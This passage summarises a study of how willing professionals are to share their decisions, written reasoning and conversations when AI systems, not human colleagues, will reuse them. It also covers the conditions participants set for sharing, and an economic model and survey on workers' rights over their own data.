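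Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied what people would release when the material included their reasons. Sixty-one professionals handled a simulated work problem, such as a customer demanding a discount, explained their decisions in writing and discussed them with simulated colleagues. A language model turned their decisions, explanations and discussions into reusable advice, which the participants could correct. Of the 30 people told that AI systems would reuse the material, 23 (76.7%) agreed to share at least some of it, compared with 30 of the 31 (96.8%) told that human professionals would reuse it.

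The two groups differed most on written reasoning, which two-thirds of the AI group released, compared with 87% of the other group. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. Among those who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their written reasoning and 65% released their conversations. Some thought conversations were too personal or too easy to take out of context. A supervisor's passing remark would also appear in those conversations.

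People in the AI group said they would be more willing to share if they could review, correct, restrict or withdraw their material, and if they received credit for it. Both conditions mattered more to them than to the group sharing with humans. An individual right to sell data may not be enough, according to Cullen and colleagues' model, because each sale improves the AI and weakens everyone else's bargaining position. In the same model, workers who own their data jointly and bargain together have no reason to hide what they know. About 70% of the workers who were asked in the 2025 survey favoured the individual right, making it the most popular of the three policies.
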